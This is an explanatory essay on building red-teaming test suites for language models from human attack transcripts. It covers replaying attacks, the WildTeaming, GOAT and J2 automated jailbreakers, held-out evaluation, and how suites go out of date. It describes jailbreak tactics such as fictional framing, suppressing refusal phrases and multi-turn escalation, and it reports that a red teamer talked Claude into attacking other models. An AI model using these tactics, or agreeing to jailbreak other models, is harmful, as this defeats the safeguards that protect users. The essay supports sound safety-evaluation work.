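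A sample of 200 successes is also small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the kinds are. At 95% confidence, the true chance is within about 36 percentage points of the estimate for 200 successes and within about 3.6 points for 20,000. The typical error is much smaller than this worst case, but 11% is still a rough figure.

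#### An application to AI agents

Li, Hays and colleagues adapted the idea to decide when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. An ordinary margin of error is valid only if the tester chose the number of tests in advance. A developer who checks the estimate after every batch and stops once it looks low enough will too often stop early. Their method gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks.

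The researchers tested the method on 5,001 real sessions with programming agents. A language model described what had gone wrong in the failed sessions, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into 538 kinds of failure. In simulations that sampled these sessions at random, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. That is a modest assurance for so much testing, since at most 21% of the sessions contained any failure. Broader categories would have allowed testing to stop sooner.

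They also tried replacing most of the reliable labels with labels from a cheaper, imperfect judge and correcting for its errors. This reduced the number of reliable labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. That may be worthwhile when a program can run the sessions all night, but not when each session requires a skilled attacker.

These were ordinary failures, not attacks. The method can account for differences between the test tasks and those after release only if the developer knows what the differences are, and nobody knows how contest entrants' attacks differ from those of criminals.

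### Building human attacks into a suite

Once a developer knows which human attacks are missing, the main ways to add them are replaying the transcripts, recombining their tactics, and building an attacker that imitates people.

#### Replaying transcripts

Replaying is the simplest method. The developer sends the same messages to a new model, in the same scenario, and judges the replies. The developer should run each attack several times, because a model's responses vary, and include failed attacks, because an attack the old model resisted may work on the new one.

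Conversations are harder to replay than single messages. A person's third message may refer to the old model's second reply, and the new model may have answered differently. If the developer sends only the person's messages, the conversation can stop making sense. If the developer also inserts the old replies, the new model appears to have already started cooperating, which few real attackers could arrange. A developer could run both versions, but neither reproduces how the person would have responded to the new model.

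Replays are a good way to check whether an old weakness has returned, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe, because the attackers can't revise the attempts that fail. OpenAI's replay on GPT-5.6 had this limitation.

#### Recombining tactics

A developer can get more variety by separating the tactics from the requests they came with. WildTeaming did this in 2024 with two large collections of real chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack anything:

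1. Its developers selected single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept the prompts that drew harmful replies from a lightly protected model.
2. GPT-4 separated each prompt's underlying request from its tactics.
3. For each new harmful request, the system picked several tactics at random and had a language model rewrite the request with them.
4. Two filters discarded versions that had drifted off the subject or become harmless.
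5. The system tried the remaining versions on the target.

On 159 HarmBench requests, WildTeaming succeeded against GPT-4 about as often as PAIR, a program that has a language model revise one attack after each reply (79.9% and 78.6%). But WildTeaming was better at finding several different attacks for the same request. Its developers measured how often each method could find one, two, three, four and five different successful attacks within 30 tries, and these five rates averaged 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. WildTeaming's successful attacks also contained more clusters of tactics, 39 compared with PAIR's 29.

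Here, two attacks counted as different if a program that compares meanings rated them less than 75% similar. Two versions of one tactic could count as different if the stories around them differed enough, so the number of tactics is probably the better evidence of breadth.

The choice of transcripts also limits what WildTeaming can add. It used only single-turn conversations, so it could not capture how people build up to a request over several turns. It also kept only prompts that had worked on a weak model, which leaves out attacks that need a particular kind of target. WildTeaming then picks tactics at random, which does not reproduce how people choose and order them. It can widen a suite, but its success rate does not estimate how often chatbot users would succeed.

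#### Prompting a model to attack as people do

GOAT, an automated attacker from Meta, chooses its tactics during the conversation. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, 2024) designed it to imitate ordinary users, who rarely perfect one clever prompt but may try several widely shared tricks in the same chat. They took a language model without safety training and gave it descriptions and examples of seven tactics from human testing and published research, including fictional scenarios and ways of discouraging the target model from using its usual refusal phrases. Before each message, the attacker writes down its observations about the target's last reply, how close it is to its goal and which tactic it will use next.

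GOAT tried each of 100 harmful requests in ten conversations of at most five turns. It succeeded at least once on 97% of the requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. It did better than Crescendo when both had five turns and used the same attacker model.

These figures count a request as broken if the judge marked any of up to 50 replies as unsafe, so false successes may have raised them. The comparison with Crescendo is less affected, because the judge had the same number of chances to be wrong about each.

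GOAT's successful conversations with Llama 3.1 usually began with a hypothetical scenario and used a more even mix of tactics by the end. Pavlova and colleagues did not compare this pattern with human transcripts, so it's unclear whether people would have made the same choices. They wanted GOAT to handle known kinds of attack so that human testers could explore new ones.

#### Adding experts' strategies

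Scale AI's J2 method, described in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), relies more directly on expert attackers. An experienced red teamer first persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a long conversation, to help test other models. The same conversation worked on most of the other commercial models the researchers tried, so they could use leading models as attackers despite those models' safety training.

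Each attacker then works in cycles. In each cycle, it plans an attack, holds a conversation of a few turns with the target, receives a judge's verdict and considers what to change. Its past failures stay in its context so it can learn from them. It first gets up to ten cycles to try its own strategies. If these fail, it gets up to ten cycles with each of eight strategies written by expert red teamers, starting each one without the earlier failures in its context.

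With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, J2 succeeded on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, about as many as expert red teamers. Against the more robust Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best J2 attacker succeeded on 60.5%, less than the best other attack in the comparison. In its summary, Scale AI described the method as not quite as effective as a team of professionals.

The human strategies raised success most clearly against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this does not prove that they were better than the attacker's own strategies. The attacker received them after failing ten times, and they gave it eight fresh starts and up to 80 more conversations. Kritz and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond ten cycles, so the extra conversations alone probably don't explain the whole gain. Giving the attacker eight more fresh starts with its own strategies would show how much the experts contributed.

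J2 also did things that people tend not to do. For example, OpenAI's o3 packed many tricks into a single message, along with enough technical detail to sound like an expert. Such attacks are useful for finding new failures, but an attacker that behaves unlike people may be a worse guide to what people will achieve.

#### Training on transcripts

A developer could instead train a model to predict a human attacker's next message from everything before it. Zeng and colleagues trained a program on a few hundred examples, but it learnt only to reword requests persuasively. A model that imitates attackers would also have to learn how people react to a refusal, when they change tactics and when they give up. Its training data would therefore need to include failed attempts and the target's replies, but Scale AI left both out of its public collection.

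If the developer then rewarded the imitator for successful attacks, the imitator might become stronger but would probably drift from human behaviour towards whatever worked best. It makes sense to keep two attackers, one that stays close to human behaviour and is used to predict what people will achieve, and another that looks for failures by any method.

### Testing the imitation on new people

A suite built from transcripts will do well on those transcripts, so the developer needs to test it on others that weren't used to build it. Splitting the attempts at random is not enough. One entrant in the indirect-injection competition produced 63 nearly identical attacks, and a random split would put some of these in each half. The suite would then appear to predict new attacks when it had been built from near copies of them.

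There are better ways to hold transcripts back:

- **By person.** All of one person's attempts go on the same side of the split, which tests whether the suite works for people it has not seen.
- **By date.** The developer builds the suite from attempts before a certain day and tests it on later ones, which shows how quickly it goes out of date.
- **By target.** The test uses attacks on models that do not appear in the building data, which is closest to the situation before a release.

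Copied attacks can undermine all of these splits by appearing on both sides. If two people used a template from the same website, the developer should keep both people on the same side when testing on new attackers. When splitting by date, the developer can leave repeated templates in, because later attackers will reuse old ones, but should report the results with and without them.

For each held-out group, the developer can measure how many of its failures and tactics the suite covers, and whether the suite's success rate matches the group's. The developer can also compare the suite's coverage with that of a second group of people. If the second group finds only 50% of the failures the first group found, a suite that finds 45% does nearly as well as another human team of that size.

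#### Can a classifier spot the imitations?

Another test is to mix real and imitated attempts on the same scenarios and train a classifier to separate them. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the classifier reaches 90% accuracy on people left out of its training data, the imitation differs from human attacks in some consistent way.

The classifier may be relying on trivial differences, such as people's typing errors or the punctuation that language models favour. The developer should therefore repeat the test without the wording, using only the coded sequence of tactics, the number of turns and the point at which the attacker gave up. If the classifier still succeeds, the program probably makes different choices from people. The developer can then use the features that the classifier relies on to work out what to change.

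An accuracy near 50% is encouraging only if the classifier can detect real differences. The developer can check this by having it separate human attempts from those of an ordinary static suite, which should be easy. The classifier should also fail to separate the attempts of two random groups of people. With only 200 test attempts, chance alone could produce an accuracy anywhere between about 43% and 57%.

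Even a perfect score on this test does not guarantee the right success rate. A small share of attempts may account for most of the successes, and a classifier could miss differences in those attempts without losing much accuracy. The developer therefore also needs to compare success rates.

The main results for WildTeaming, GOAT and J2 show how often their attacks succeed, not how well the systems predict the behaviour of people they have not seen. Kritz and colleagues also compared J2's success rate with people's, and the WildTeaming paper measured the variety of its attacks. The high success rates are evidence that these systems are useful attackers, but not that they imitate people accurately.

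### When transcripts go out of date

Human transcripts become less useful over time because developers fix the weaknesses that people used, new products give attackers new targets, and people switch tactics. Publication can speed this up. WildTeaming used its tactics to produce a public training set of 262,000 examples, and a model trained on it will probably resist those tactics better than new ones that would otherwise be equally effective.

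A developer can watch for this by collecting a small batch of new human attacks for each major release and measuring the suite's coverage of it before adding anything. If coverage of failures falls from 70% to 40%, the suite needs new attacks. The developer should keep the old attacks to check that old weaknesses stay fixed, but report their results separately, because hundreds of obsolete attacks would lower the average success rate and make the model look safer.

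The attacker model also becomes outdated. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, after removing the safety training of 22 models. Against a fixed set of targets, attackers that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning succeeded more often, while more capable targets were harder to break. An old attacker will therefore tend to succeed less against newer targets, even if real attackers, who can use the newest models, do as well as before.

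A suite that copies past human attacks may miss future ones, which is a serious objection to the whole approach. It may be worst at representing attackers who use AI, because someone who once knew two or three tactics can now ask an agent to combine dozens. Dheekonda, whose team built the agent that attacked Llama Scout, acknowledged to Help Net Security that such tools let people do work that used to require programming skill.

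Holding out transcripts by date partly answers the objection, because it measures how much the suite missed the last time attackers changed tactics. If a suite built from attacks up to March covers 60% of the failures people found in September, the developer has some idea of what to expect six months from now. But this assumes tactics will keep changing at about the same speed, and a new tool could change them much faster.

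The developer can collect new data on AI-assisted attackers instead of waiting for it. It could randomly assign some human testers to work by hand and others to use the best attack tools available, so that skill does not explain the difference in results. The transcripts would show which failures people find only with the tools, and the developer could build a separate imitation of the testers who used them. The tools would need updating at each release, since last year's agent would already be outdated.

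Records of attacks can't include tactics that nobody has thought of yet. The best available protection is to supplement attackers that imitate recorded attacks with ones that search for new tactics, as GPT-Red did when it found the fake chain-of-thought attack. Human testers can then try the new attacks to see whether they work with the access and time people really have.
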